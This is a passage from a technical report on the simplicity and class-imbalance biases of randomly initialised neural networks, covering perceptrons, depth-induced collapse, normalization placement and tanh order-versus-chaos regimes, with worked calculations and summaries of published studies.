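| Both | 3 | 0111 | 0111 |

Each row has probability 1/4. If the two weights are independent and identically distributed, each column has probability 1/2, which reproduces the earlier values of 1/4 and 1/8.

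### Why a uniform t favours unbalanced functions

A function picked uniformly from all $2^{128}$ functions of seven bits outputs 1 on about 64 inputs, with a standard deviation of about 6. The chance that it outputs 1 on five or fewer inputs, or on 123 or more, is about $10^{-30}$. For the bias-free perceptron, that chance is 11/128, or 8.6%.

The effect on individual functions depends on how many functions share each value of $t$. If the perceptron can compute $|\mathbb{F}_t|$ functions with $t$ ones, their average probability is $2^{-n}/|\mathbb{F}_t|$. Only one function has $t = 0$, so for seven bits it gets the full 1/128. Seven functions have $t = 1$, each of which gives 1 on a single input with a single 1 in it, and they get 1/896 each. At $t = 64$ there are 1,066,044 functions, as many as a bias-free perceptron can compute on six bits, and their average probability is $7 \times 10^{-9}$.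 (The same rule gives 370 functions for five bits and $t = 16$, which is the number that Mingard and colleagues found in $10^{10}$ draws.)

In a perceptron, the very unbalanced functions have this advantage, but it does not keep shrinking all the way to perfect balance. The seven-bit perceptron can compute about 347 million functions, or 2.7 million per value of $t$, so some slightly unbalanced functions must be less probable on average than the balanced ones. A network that can compute every function has a much steeper bias. Its probability of $t = 64$ is divided among $2.4 \times 10^{37}$ balanced functions of seven bits, so if its $t$ were also uniform, their average probability would be about $3 \times 10^{-40}$. Mingard and colleagues found that $t$ is even more concentrated at the extremes in networks with ReLU layers than in the perceptron, and proved that depth increases this concentration.

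The theorem also bounds formula length in terms of class imbalance. A function with $t$ ones needs at most $n \times \min(t, 2^n - t) - 1$ binary operations, so the 8.6% of draws with at most five ones or at most five zeros all have formulas with no more than 34 operations. This argument proves that the bias exists, whereas the general bound on $P(f)$ shows only that a strongly biased network must favour simple functions.

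### Functions with the same number of ones

We can test whether anything besides imbalance affects a function's probability by comparing functions with the same $t$. If only imbalance mattered, these functions would all be equally probable.

Mingard and colleagues drew $10^8$ sets of Gaussian weights for the seven-bit perceptron and made separate rank plots for functions with 47 ones and with 64 ones. Probabilities varied widely within each group. The most common functions with 64 ones were the seven that copy an input bit, and these were more common than any function with 47 ones. No rule as short as copying a bit gives exactly 47 ones. Functions in both groups were far less likely than the constant function, which has probability 1/128, so imbalance still had the larger effect.

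The extra bias is easy to measure for uniform weights, because the probability of copying a given bit is $1/(2^n\,n!)$, as calculated earlier. For seven bits, this probability is $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$, about 210 times the average for functions with 64 ones. For five bits, it is only 3 times the corresponding average, and about 10 times with Gaussian weights, according to Mingard and colleagues.

They also plotted probability against LZ complexity separately for several values of $t$. Simpler functions tended to be more probable, and the range of complexities was wider for $t = 16$ and $t = 64$ than for $t = 9$ and $t = 41$. When $t$ is a power of two, a function can follow a simple rule. For example, "the first bit is 1 and the next two are 0" has exactly 16 ones, and a bias-free perceptron can compute it.

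Mingard and colleagues' explanation for the extra bias is partly a conjecture. The weights that compute a given function form a cone bounded by linear inequalities. For the function that copies the last bit, only one inequality involves more than two weights, and it requires the last weight to outweigh the rest combined. Other functions need $n - 2$ inequalities that involve more than two weights. Mingard and colleagues expect functions with more complicated conditions to have smaller cones, but they did not prove it.

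Imbalance alone can explain some patterns that look like extra structure. On the inputs whose last bit is 0, the last weight has no effect, so the seven-bit perceptron acts as a six-bit one and the theorem applies again. With probability 1/64, or 1.56%, it outputs 0 on all 64 of these inputs, so its truth table has a 0 in every second place. A model in which $t$ is uniform and all functions with the same $t$ are equally likely gives almost the same probability, 1.55%. The probability of a single balanced function, such as 0101…, is much better evidence of extra structure, because the same model gives it a probability of only about $3 \times 10^{-40}$. If a network can compute every function, drawing the same balanced function twice in $10^8$ samples is enough to rule that model out.

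Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on balanced targets and found that error rose with the targets' complexity. Imbalance in the targets cannot explain this, but the result supports a conclusion about the prior only if training roughly follows the prior.

### Inputs coded as −1 and +1

Coding the inputs as −1 and +1 and using a perceptron with no bias term removes the class imbalance. Reversing every input bit then reverses the sign of the sum, so each input that gives 1 has an opposite that gives 0, and $t$ is exactly $2^{n-1}$. Any remaining preference for some functions over others cannot come from class imbalance.

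The three-input case can be worked out by hand. The perceptron can compute 14 functions, all with four ones. Six of them copy one bit or its negation, which happens when one weight has a larger magnitude than the other two combined. The other eight are majority votes among the three bits, with some bits possibly negated. A copy needs no binary operations and a majority vote needs four.

| Weight distribution | Each copying function | Each majority function |
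|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| Gaussian | 0.108 | 0.044 |

The simpler functions are more probable under both distributions, by a factor of 1.3 for uniform weights and 2.5 for Gaussian ones. Uniform weights come from a box that extends furthest towards its corners, where all the weights have similar magnitudes, so a single weight dominates less often than it does with Gaussian weights, which favour no direction. The difference matches what Mingard and colleagues found on 0/1 inputs, where the two distributions have exactly the same $P(t)$ but the uniform one gives less simplicity bias within each $t$. On −1/+1 inputs, they found that the probabilities of a small perceptron's functions varied strongly and fell as LZ complexity rose.

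They describe the loss of entropy bias on −1/+1 inputs as an exception caused by a special symmetry, and find that the entropy bias returns as the bias term grows.

### Bias terms

A very small bias term can change the output only on the all-zeros input, where the sum would otherwise be exactly zero. Half of the time it changes that output from 0 to 1, which increases $t$ by one, and otherwise $t$ stays the same. The probability of "always 0" therefore falls from $2^{-n}$ to $2^{-(n+1)}$, and "always 1", which was impossible without the bias, also has probability $2^{-(n+1)}$. Every other value of $t$ keeps its probability of $2^{-n}$.

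As the bias term grows, this small loss reverses, and the two constant functions eventually share nearly all the probability. To study simplicity apart from imbalance, an experimenter should therefore compare functions with the same $t$.

### Untrained networks on real images

The bias towards unbalanced labellings also appears with image inputs. Mingard and colleagues found it when they drew $10^5$ sets of weights for a convolutional network, a kind designed for images, and recorded its yes-or-no outputs on 100 images.

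Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2024) developed a theory of this effect in *Initial Guessing Bias*. They passed images of dogs and cats through two untrained convolutional networks. The one with tanh activations and average pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring values with their mean, usually labelled about half of the images "dog". The one with ReLU activations and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each group, usually gave nearly all of the images the same label. The favoured class varies between initializations, so each class still receives half of the labels on average.

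The cause is an offset in the hidden layers. ReLU outputs are never negative, so each hidden unit has a positive average over the dataset. The random output weights turn these averages into a constant, which is added to the output for every image. If the constant is large compared with the differences between images, it decides the class of nearly all of them. Francazi and colleagues measure this with a ratio:

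$$\gamma = \frac{\text{variance of the average output across initializations}}{\text{variance of the output across inputs}}$$

For one wide hidden layer and centred random inputs, they proved that the bias is absent exactly when the hidden units average zero after activation and pooling. With such inputs, tanh meets this condition because it is symmetric about zero. Subtracting a suitable constant from the ReLU greatly reduces the bias. Max pooling over large groups increases the bias, and so does using data that is not centred on zero, such as pixel values between 0 and 1. Depth amplifies an existing bias but cannot create one.

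This theory also gives a reason for the perceptron results. Suppose the outputs are normally distributed over the inputs. Then the fraction of inputs in a class is

$$G = \Phi(\sqrt{\gamma}\,\delta)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\delta$ is a standard normal number that changes with each initialization. If $\gamma$ is 0, then $G$ is always 1/2. If $\gamma$ is 1, then $G = \Phi(\delta)$, which is uniform between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is larger, $G$ piles up near 0 and 1. Bassi, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Meets Trainability*, identified $\gamma = 1$ as the boundary between neutral and biased networks.

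A perceptron with no bias term lies on that boundary when its inputs are 0/1. Each input bit has mean 1/2 and variance 1/4, so if the weights have variance $\sigma_w^2$, both variances in the ratio are $n\sigma_w^2/4$ and $\gamma$ is 1. On −1/+1 inputs the average output is zero, so $\gamma$ is 0 and the classes are always balanced. Adding a bias term with variance $\sigma_b^2$ raises $\gamma$ on 0/1 inputs to $1 + 4\sigma_b^2/(n\sigma_w^2)$, which is 1.57 for seven bits if the two variances are equal. The formula for $G$ is a large-$n$ approximation, but the theorem is exact for every $n$.

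Bassi and colleagues also proved that, for unrelated inputs, $\gamma$ determines the correlation $c$ between a wide network's outputs on two inputs:

$$c = \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

When $\gamma = 1$, the correlation is therefore 1/2. In this special case, the probabilities of all sign patterns have an exact formula and $t$ is uniform. A wide network with one ReLU layer, no bias terms and centred random inputs has $c = 1/\pi$ and $\gamma \approx 0.47$, so its class fractions vary widely but are most often near one half.

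These image studies all measure only the fraction of inputs in each class, the equivalent of $t$. They are evidence for entropy bias in realistic networks, but they do not show whether a network prefers simple functions among balanced ones. Real images also strengthen the entropy bias, because they resemble one another more than random inputs do.

### What the imbalance does to training

On a dataset with equally common classes, a strong initial preference for one class limits accuracy until training removes it. If a network assigns 90% of the examples to one of two classes, at least 40% of its answers are wrong. Francazi and colleagues varied the bias in an image classifier by changing only how they centred the data, and the more biased networks took longer to improve.

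The loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, can make this worse. *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) compared the standard cross-entropy loss with two losses designed to tolerate wrong labels, which give little or no weight to examples whose labels the network assigns very low probability. An untrained network that puts nearly all its probability on one class assigns low probability to most correct labels from the other classes. Under the piecewise-zero loss, which ignores such examples completely, the favoured class drove almost all of the training, and accuracy stayed perfect on that class but poor on the others.

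Bassi and colleagues dispute Francazi and colleagues' suggestion that a neutral network, one that initially favors no class, is the best starting point for training. Deep networks train well when gradients, which determine how each weight changes, neither vanish nor explode as they pass through the layers. Bassi and colleagues proved that in wide networks without normalization, the initialization with stable gradients is strongly biased towards one class. In their experiment with a tanh network on two classes of clothing images, the network with that initialization learned fastest and lost its bias early in training, while the neutral one performed poorly. They also rescaled the weights of a large pretrained image model before training it further. Smaller weights increased its class bias, larger weights reduced it, and both changes made training worse.

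Normalization layers, which most modern networks contain, also affect class imbalance. Batch normalization rescales each unit's values across a group of examples, and layer normalization rescales all the values in a layer for a single example. Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2025), in *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, proved that either kind gives balanced guesses in a random ReLU network if it comes after the ReLU, where it can remove the positive average of the ReLU's outputs. If it comes before, the ReLU creates a new offset, and the resulting bias stays moderate at any depth with batch normalization but grows with depth with layer normalization. Random inputs and the CIFAR-10 photographs gave similar distributions of guesses. The MNIST digits, whose pixels have similar values across the whole dataset, fitted the theory less well, though placement had the same kind of effect.

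In one test, moving batch normalization after the activation made a small residual image classifier learn faster and more evenly across classes. This does not contradict Bassi and colleagues, because a suitable weight variance is not enough to stabilize the gradients in batch-normalized networks, so the trade-off they describe no longer holds.

An initial imbalance can also help when the data are unbalanced. Mingard and colleagues shifted the bias term of the last layer so that the untrained network labelled more or fewer inputs 1, then trained it to separate one class of handwritten characters from all the others. Shifts towards the common class generally raised test accuracy. For a fully connected network on MNIST digits, accuracy peaked where the untrained network's average number of ones was close to the true number, but the other combinations of network and data had no such clear peak.

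An initial preference may last longer in some parts of a network than in others. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that language models with random weights strongly prefer particular next words or word fragments. It also reports that in the layer before the output, where training acts less directly, the largest value in a random network consistently falls at one of the same few positions, whatever the input sequence. In a model trained for one pass through a large collection of web text, traces of the original preference remained throughout training. The paper proposes using these traces as a fingerprint to identify a model.

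## Testing the effect of depth

Each ReLU layer makes a random network's outputs on different inputs more alike. With enough layers, the network almost always computes one of the two constant functions, which give every input the same output. Constant functions are the simplest, so a deeper network looks more biased towards simplicity even as its prior becomes useless for learning any other function. An experiment on depth therefore has to separate this collapse from a preference for simple functions that still depend on the input.

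### Repeating the correlation map

Without bias terms, the recursion for the arc-cosine kernel depends only on the correlation $c=\cos\theta$ between the outputs on two inputs. The next layer's correlation is

$$c' = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives

$$1-c' = (1-\cos\theta) - \frac{\sin\theta-\theta\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

The last term is positive, so the correlation always rises. For small angles $1-\cos\theta$ is about $\theta^2/2$ and $\sin\theta-\theta\cos\theta$ is about $\theta^3/3$, so the new angle $\theta'$ satisfies

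$$\theta'^2 \approx \theta^2 - \frac{2\theta^3}{3\pi}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{\theta'} \approx \frac{1}{\theta} + \frac{1}{3\pi}$$

Each layer adds the same amount to $1/\theta$. After many layers the starting angle hardly matters, and $\theta \approx 3\pi/L$ for $L$ hidden layers. It follows that

$$1-c \approx \frac{9\pi^2}{2L^2}, \qquad \Pr(\text{outputs differ}) = \frac{\theta}{\pi} \approx \frac{3}{L}$$

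Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, proved this rate for the correlation.

The table extends the earlier two-layer example to greater depths. The inputs are again seven bits coded as −1 and +1. Neighbours differ in one bit, and opposites differ in every bit.

| Hidden layers | Correlation of neighbours | Neighbours get different outputs | Opposites get different outputs | $3/L$ |
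|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.714 | 0.247 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.761 | 0.225 | 0.500 | – |
| 2 | 0.796 | 0.207 | 0.397 | – |
| 5 | 0.865 | 0.168 | 0.262 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.920 | 0.128 | 0.174 | 0.300 |
| 20 | 0.962 | 0.088 | 0.107 | 0.150 |
| 50 | 0.990 | 0.046 | 0.050 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.030 |

The limit $3/L$ is inaccurate at ordinary depths. For neighbours, $3/(L+14)$ is within 3% of the exact value for networks with 10 to 100 layers.

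These pairwise probabilities also bound the probability that the network computes a non-constant function. The seven-bit inputs form 448 neighbouring pairs, and any non-constant function gives different outputs on at least seven of them. The expected number of such pairs is about $448 \times 3/L$, so the probability of a non-constant function is at most about $192/L$. This bound is loose, but it goes to zero as $L$ grows, so in the limit the two constant functions share all the probability, with 1/2 each by symmetry.

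The last rows of the table show that depth also makes the network treat close and distant inputs more alike. At two layers, opposite inputs are almost twice as likely as neighbours to get different outputs, but at 100 layers the ratio is only 1.05. When all pairs have the same correlation, a function's probability depends only on its number of ones, as in the case of correlation 1/2 solved earlier. So in the limit of large depth, the bias towards simple rules disappears even among the rare non-constant functions, and copying an input bit becomes about as unlikely as any other balanced function.

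### Bias terms and finite width

Bias terms can make the collapse much faster. With $\sigma_w=\sigma_b=1$ and −1/+1 inputs, the output variance is 2 at every layer, and half of it comes from that layer's bias term, which all inputs share. Each layer therefore at least halves $1-c$. After ten hidden layers, the probability that neighbours get different outputs is at most 0.5%, compared with 13% without bias terms. Hayou and colleagues showed that a ReLU network with bias terms collapses exponentially whenever $\sigma_w$ is below $\sqrt2$.

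Finite width also affects how fast the angle between two inputs shrinks with depth. In *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Jakub and Nica (2023) measured this angle in 5,000 random ReLU networks of width 256 and found that it shrank faster than the infinite-width rule predicted. Their formula multiplies the typical angle by an extra factor of about $e^{-L/n}$, where $n$ here is the width. For layers of 40 units, that factor is 0.82 at eight layers and 0.08 at a hundred.

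However, the typical angle differs from the average angle. Jakub and Nica's formulas also give the spread of the logarithm of the angle. This spread grows with depth, which almost exactly cancels the extra shrinkage when one averages over networks. The table is therefore still a fair guide to how often two inputs get different outputs in a narrow network, but a smaller share of the networks accounts for those differences, and the rest have collapsed further than the table indicates.

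### The depth theorem

Mingard and colleagues proved that, in a ReLU network with Gaussian weights, no bias terms and infinitely wide layers, adding a hidden layer never raises the mean entropy of the function on any finite set of inputs. It lowers the mean entropy if any two of those inputs have a correlation below 1.

The proof starts from the fact that every correlation rises. Let $p$ be the fraction of inputs that the network maps to 1. The mean of $p^k$ is the probability that $k$ inputs, chosen at random with repetition, all give 1, and this probability rises with the correlations. The mean of $p$ itself is always 1/2. Since $p$ and $1-p$ have the same distribution, expanding the logarithms in the entropy gives

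$$\langle H\rangle \ln 2 = 1 - 2\sum_{k\ge 2}\frac{\langle p^k\rangle}{k(k-1)}$$

where angle brackets denote averages over initializations. Every term in the sum rises with depth, so the mean entropy falls.

With bias terms, the theorem still holds if $\sigma_b$ is above 1. For smaller values, Mingard and colleagues proved it only beyond some sufficient number of layers. The difficulty is that a shared bias can lower the correlation between outputs when the inputs have different norms, as 0/1 strings with different numbers of ones do. For example, if two outputs have variances of 1 and 100 and a correlation of 1, adding a shared bias of variance 1 lowers the correlation to 0.77. On −1/+1 inputs all variances are equal, so a shared bias cannot lower the correlations and the theorem needs no condition on $\sigma_b$.

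The effect of depth depends on the ReLU. Mingard and colleagues also proved that a network with linear activations and no bias terms has the same distribution of $t$ as a perceptron, whatever its depth. Its weight matrices multiply into a single weight vector whose direction is uniformly random, and only the direction affects the signs of the outputs.

### Sampling networks with more layers

Mingard and colleagues also sampled $P(t)$ for seven inputs, hidden layers of 64 units and $\sigma_w=1$. On 0/1 inputs, the perceptron without a bias term gives the flat distribution described in the previous section. Adding ReLU layers raised both ends of the distribution and lowered the middle, which stayed fairly flat even with eight layers. The probability of "always 0" rose towards 1/2 with more layers. On −1/+1 inputs, the perceptron always gives $t=64$, but after a few layers the distribution looked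 much like the one for 0/1 inputs.

Valle Pérez and colleagues compared networks of different depths in 2018, using Lempel-Ziv complexity. They drew $10^6$ sets of Gaussian weights for seven-input networks with 0, 1, 2, 5 and 8 hidden layers of 40 units, and plotted the distribution of the resulting functions' complexity. Complex functions became more common as depth increased from zero to two layers, after which the distribution shifted towards simpler functions.

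They attribute the initial rise to expressivity, because the perceptron can compute only a tiny fraction of the functions that a network with two hidden layers can. Beyond two hidden layers, extra layers add almost no new functions, and the trend towards simplicity dominates.

The rise does not conflict with the depth theorem, which concerns entropy. In a wide network without bias terms, mean entropy and average sensitivity both fall from the first layer onwards, but a deeper network's functions can be more unbalanced on average and still compress less well. Whether complexity rises or falls with depth therefore depends on the measure used. The perceptron's functions all cut the cube with a plane, so their truth tables are regular even when they are balanced.

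The experiment stops at eight layers, well short of full collapse. At that depth, the infinite-width rule still gives neighbouring inputs different outputs 14% of the time. Bias terms make little difference here, because the weights were large enough to outweigh bias terms of the same variance.

### How many bits must change to change the answer

For long inputs, truth tables are too large to write out, but we can still ask how far an input is from the nearest one with a different output. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2019), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, answered this question for wide random ReLU networks on strings of $n$ bits coded as −1 and +1. They used the Hamming distance, which is the number of bits in which two strings differ.

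Their heuristic argument is for networks without bias terms. Flipping one bit changes the network's output, before the threshold, by a normally distributed amount with variance of about $4Q/n$, where $Q$ is the variance of the output. If the changes from successive random flips are independent, $h$ flips change the output by an amount with variance of about $4hQ/n$. This matches $Q$ when $h$ is about $n/4$, so it takes about $n/4$ random flips to change the sign.

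To find the nearest differently classified input, one chooses the most damaging bit each time. The largest of $n$ independent normal changes is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations, so each flip moves the output by about $\sqrt{8Q\ln n/n}$, and roughly $\sqrt{n/(8\ln n)}$ flips are enough. The formal proof gives a slightly larger constant. For large $n$, the average distance is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi\ln n}}$$

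They also proved that the number of random flips needed to change the output grows at least linearly with $n$. For a function chosen uniformly at random, the nearest input with a different output is one flip away on average, and changing the output takes an average of two random flips.

Simulations of networks with two hidden layers confirmed both results. The constant for the distance to the nearest differently classified input was within 1.5% of its theoretical value, and the number of random flips needed to change the classification was about $n/3$. The square-root formula fits only for inputs of about 100 bits or more. For seven bits it gives 0.76, which is less than the smallest possible distance, 1. Even with 50 bits, an exhaustive search in the paper's 2018 preprint found that 45% of random inputs had a differently classified neighbour one flip away.

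This work measures simplicity as insensitivity to changes in the input, which is narrower than having a short description. De Palma and colleagues point out that the bias toward insensitive functions makes the probability of parity exponentially small in $n$.

Without bias terms, the bound on the nearest distance is the same at every depth. This is consistent with the collapse because the two results take different limits. Neighbouring strings of $n$ bits start at an angle of about $2/\sqrt n$. Each layer adds $1/(3\pi)$ to $1/\theta$, so halving that angle takes about $4.7\sqrt n$ layers, which is about 12 for seven bits but 130 for a 784-pixel image. Unrelated inputs start at a right angle, and their angle halves in about five layers. In a network with many inputs, depth therefore makes the outputs for distant inputs agree long before it noticeably moves the boundaries around each input.

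De Palma and colleagues also trained 400 networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using MNIST images reduced to 784 black or white pixels. For random bit strings, the average number of bit flips needed to change the class stayed close to the predicted 4.33. For real images it was much larger. In a similar experiment, correctly classified test images were 10.5 flips from the boundary on average, and misclassified ones were 2.3 flips away. Training had moved the boundary away from the data while leaving its distance from random strings roughly unchanged.

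### Normalization and residual connections

The collapse was a practical problem before anyone linked it to simplicity. Luther and Seung (2019), in *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks*, examined the standard initialization for ReLU networks, which sets the weight variance so that the total variance of the units' weighted sums stays the same from layer to layer. With depth, the variance between inputs shrinks toward zero and the variance between initializations makes up nearly all of the total, so a deep layer maps every input to nearly the same vector.

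Batch normalization removes the decay by subtracting each unit's mean over the inputs and rescaling the result. One ReLU layer shrinks the standard deviation over unrelated inputs to 0.83 of its previous value. Batch normalization multiplies by 1.21 to restore it, which also multiplies the gradients by 1.21, so they grow about 14,000-fold over 50 layers. Luther and Seung still found that centring every unit at initialization made two convolutional networks train faster than rescaling the weights alone did.

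Layer normalization does much less to prevent the collapse. In a wide network without bias terms, the units' sums for any one input already have a mean close to zero. Normalizing before the ReLU therefore changes the length of each input's vector but not the angles between vectors, so the correlations rise as they do without it. This fits the previous section's result that class imbalance keeps growing with depth when layer normalization comes before the ReLU.

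A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. Hayou and colleagues proved that correlations in a residual ReLU network still approach 1 at the rate $1/L^2$, with a different constant. For $\sigma_w^2=2$, each residual layer averages the previous correlation with the one an ordinary layer would give, so the collapse takes twice as many layers and neighbours differ with probability about $6/L$. If the variance of each layer's output, before the input is added, is also scaled by $1/L$, the angle between two inputs levels off at a fixed value. For seven-bit neighbours, even a very deep network of this kind behaves like an ordinary network with about one hidden layer.

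*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) reported that residual connections push random networks towards low complexity, which seems to be the opposite result. It passed a grid of two-dimensional points through random networks and measured complexity as the average frequency of the waves that make up the output. In these experiments, depth raised complexity in networks with tanh and some other activations, and residual connections prevented this. The two findings agree if residual connections keep a deep network close to a shallow one, since a shallow network's output varies more than a collapsed ReLU network's and less than a deep tanh network's.

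### Telling collapse from useful simplicity

Some complexity measures cannot detect collapse. Teney and colleagues found that the complexity of random ReLU networks barely changed with depth. Their frequency measure leaves out the constant part of the output and divides by the total size of the rest, so adding a large constant to a faint, slow wave does not change its score, even though it makes the thresholded output constant.

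Jakub and Nica trained 45 fully connected architectures ten times on each of three image datasets. Networks predicted to shrink the angle between two perpendicular inputs more at initialization tended to reach lower test accuracy. The researchers trained each network for only one pass through the data, so the result is mainly about how easily networks that shrink the angle more can learn, and leaves open how well they would generalize if trained to fit the data fully.

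For Boolean functions, the first check is to report the share of draws that are constant and then recompute the complexity distribution without them. If the shift towards simple functions disappears, it was due to collapse. The second is to compare functions with the same number of ones at each depth, for instance by comparing how often networks copy an input bit with how often they compute other balanced functions. With a useful bias, the copying function remains much more frequent than the others, while in a collapsing wide network its lead shrinks. The plots by layer count from Mingard and colleagues and from Valle Pérez and colleagues don't separate these effects, since the former show only the number of ones and the latter mix functions with different numbers of ones.

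A third check needs no sampling, because the kernel gives the probability that two inputs produce different outputs. The check is the ratio of this probability for opposite inputs (all bits differ) to that for neighbouring inputs (one bit differs). A ratio close to 1 means that the prior has lost most of its information about which inputs are alike. For seven bits and no bias terms, the ratio is 1.9 at two layers, 1.35 at ten and 1.2 at twenty.

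A prior that passes all three checks may still suit some targets and not others. Teney and colleagues argue that an architecture generalizes best when the complexity it is biased toward matches the target's. They also argue that this match helps but is far from sufficient, because networks with similar complexity scores can still produce visibly different patterns.

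## Testing the effect of activation function and weight variance

ReLU networks have almost the same prior at any weight scale, but the prior of a network that uses tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1, depends on the scale. A deep tanh network with small initial weights gives similar outputs for almost all inputs, while one with large initial weights gives nearly unrelated outputs for inputs that differ in a single bit. An experimenter can therefore adjust the strength of a tanh network's simplicity bias by changing only the weight variance.

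### How the variance settles

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out what happens to a signal as it passes through a very wide random network. Give each weight the variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of units in the layer below, and each bias term the variance $\sigma_b^2$. For one input, let $q_l$ be the variance of the weighted sums in layer $l$. The next layer's variance is then

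$$q_{l+1} = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tanh^2(\sqrt{q_l}\,z)\big] + \sigma_b^2$$

where $z$ is a standard normal number. Suppose $\sigma_w=2$, there are no bias terms, and the inputs are −1 and +1. The variance in the first layer is 4, the next three values are 2.54, 2.24 and 2.16, and the sequence settles at about 2.12. This is a fixed point of the recursion, a value that the next layer reproduces. Tanh compresses large sums and the weights amplify small ones, so the variance approaches the fixed point from either side. In the simulations of Poole and colleagues this often took only four layers.

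Near zero, $\tanh(x)$ is close to $x$, so without bias terms each layer multiplies a small variance by about $\sigma_w^2$. If $\sigma_w$ is below 1, the variance shrinks to a fixed point at zero. If $\sigma_w$ is above 1, a small variance grows until the flattening of tanh balances the amplification, which gives a positive fixed point. With bias terms, the fixed point is always positive because every layer adds $\sigma_b^2$.

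### The slope that separates order from chaos

Now take two inputs that are almost the same, so that their sums at each unit differ by a small amount. Tanh multiplies that difference by the slope of its curve at that unit, and the random weights of the next layer combine the results. On average, one layer multiplies the squared difference by

$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tanh'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\big]$$

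where $q^*$ is the fixed point of the variance. If $\chi$ is below 1, nearby inputs converge as they pass through the layers, and the network is in the ordered regime. If $\chi$ is above 1, they separate, and the network is in the chaotic regime.

Without bias terms, $q^*$ is zero for any $\sigma_w$ up to 1. The slope of tanh at zero is 1, so $\chi=\sigma_w^2$, and the critical weight scale is 1. With larger weights, many units sit on the flat parts of the curve. That lowers the average slope, but never enough to bring $\chi$ back below 1:

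| $\sigma_w$ (no bias terms) | Fixed point $q^*$ | Slope $\chi$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 57 | 4.5 |

Bias terms raise the critical weight scale. For example, with $\sigma_w=1$ and $\sigma_b=0.1$, $q^*$ is 0.078 and $\chi$ is about 0.88, so the network is slightly inside the ordered regime.

*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) showed that the correlation between two inputs approaches its final value exponentially with depth. In the ordered regime, the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of $e$ every $-1/\ln\chi$ layers, or about 7.5 layers in the example just given. This number of layers grows to infinity at the boundary between the regimes, so a ten-layer network near the boundary is still far from the limit of either regime.

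The effect of the ordered regime on Boolean functions depends on whether the network has bias terms. If it does, all inputs end up with the same output and the network computes only the two constant functions, as a collapsed ReLU network does. If it doesn't, the outputs shrink towards zero, but the threshold depends only on their signs. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so the network acts like a linear one and computes the functions of a perceptron, many of which are not constant.

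### Many layers and large weights

Once the variance has settled, the correlation $c$ between two inputs changes from one layer to the next by the rule

$$c' = \frac{\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\tanh(u)\tanh(v)] + \sigma_b^2}{q^*}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are normal variables with variance $q^*$ and correlation $c$. Without bias terms, this rule leaves correlations of 0 and 1 unchanged. Between those points the curve of $c'$ against $c$ bends upwards, and in the chaotic regime it lies below the diagonal. Each layer therefore reduces a positive correlation, which tends to 0 as the layers accumulate.

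Larger weights speed this up. When $\sigma_w$ is very large, tanh acts as a step from −1 to +1, and the rule becomes

$$c' = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin c$$

For moderate weights there is no such formula for tanh, but there is one for the error function, erf, which has almost the same shape. The next table uses that formula to give the probability that a network produces different outputs for two seven-bit inputs that differ in one bit, with bits coded as −1 and +1. All the networks are infinitely wide and have no bias terms.

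| Hidden layers | ReLU | erf, $\sigma_w=2$ | Very large weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

A probability of 0.5 for every pair of inputs means that the outputs are uncorrelated and, because they are jointly normal, independent. Every function then has the same probability:

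$$P(f) = 2^{-128}$$

This is the null model from the start of the report. Mingard and colleagues gave the proof in an appendix to their preprint on an inbuilt Occam's razor. They kept the bias variance fixed and let the depth and $\sigma_w$ go to infinity. $\sigma_w$ must go to infinity because the fixed bias variance keeps the limiting correlation above zero at any finite $\sigma_w$.

Networks without bias terms are an exception if their activation function is odd, as tanh and erf are. Reversing every bit of a −1/+1 input then reverses the sign of the output, at any depth. In *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, Yang and Salman (2019) calculated that a 32-layer erf network with $\sigma_w=2$ and no bias terms gives a uniform distribution over the functions with this symmetry. Each of these $2^{64}$ functions has a probability of about $5\times10^{-20}$, and all other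 functions have probability zero.

Poole and colleagues saw chaos as a strength. They passed a circle of inputs through random networks and found that chaotic ones turned it into a tangled curve, whose curvature grew exponentially with depth but not with width. They also proved that no shallow network can efficiently compute functions of this kind. But the same result suggests that chaotic networks are a poor choice for someone who wants a prior that favours simple functions.

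### Sampling tanh and erf networks

Yang and Salman repeated the experiment of Valle Pérez and colleagues with seven-bit inputs coded as −1 and +1, two hidden layers of 40 units, and $10^4$ draws per setting. In the ReLU network, one function accounted for more than 10% of the draws. In erf networks, functions repeated less often as the weight standard deviation $\sigma_w$ increased, and at $\sigma_w=2$ no function appeared twice.

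This result rules out very common functions, but it does not show that the prior is uniform. A function with probability much below $10^{-4}$ will usually not appear twice in a sample of $10^4$ draws. In the table above, a two-layer erf network with $\sigma_w=2$ gives neighbouring inputs different outputs only 31% of the time, so a random function from that network is still less sensitive to its inputs than a truth table filled in by coin flips.

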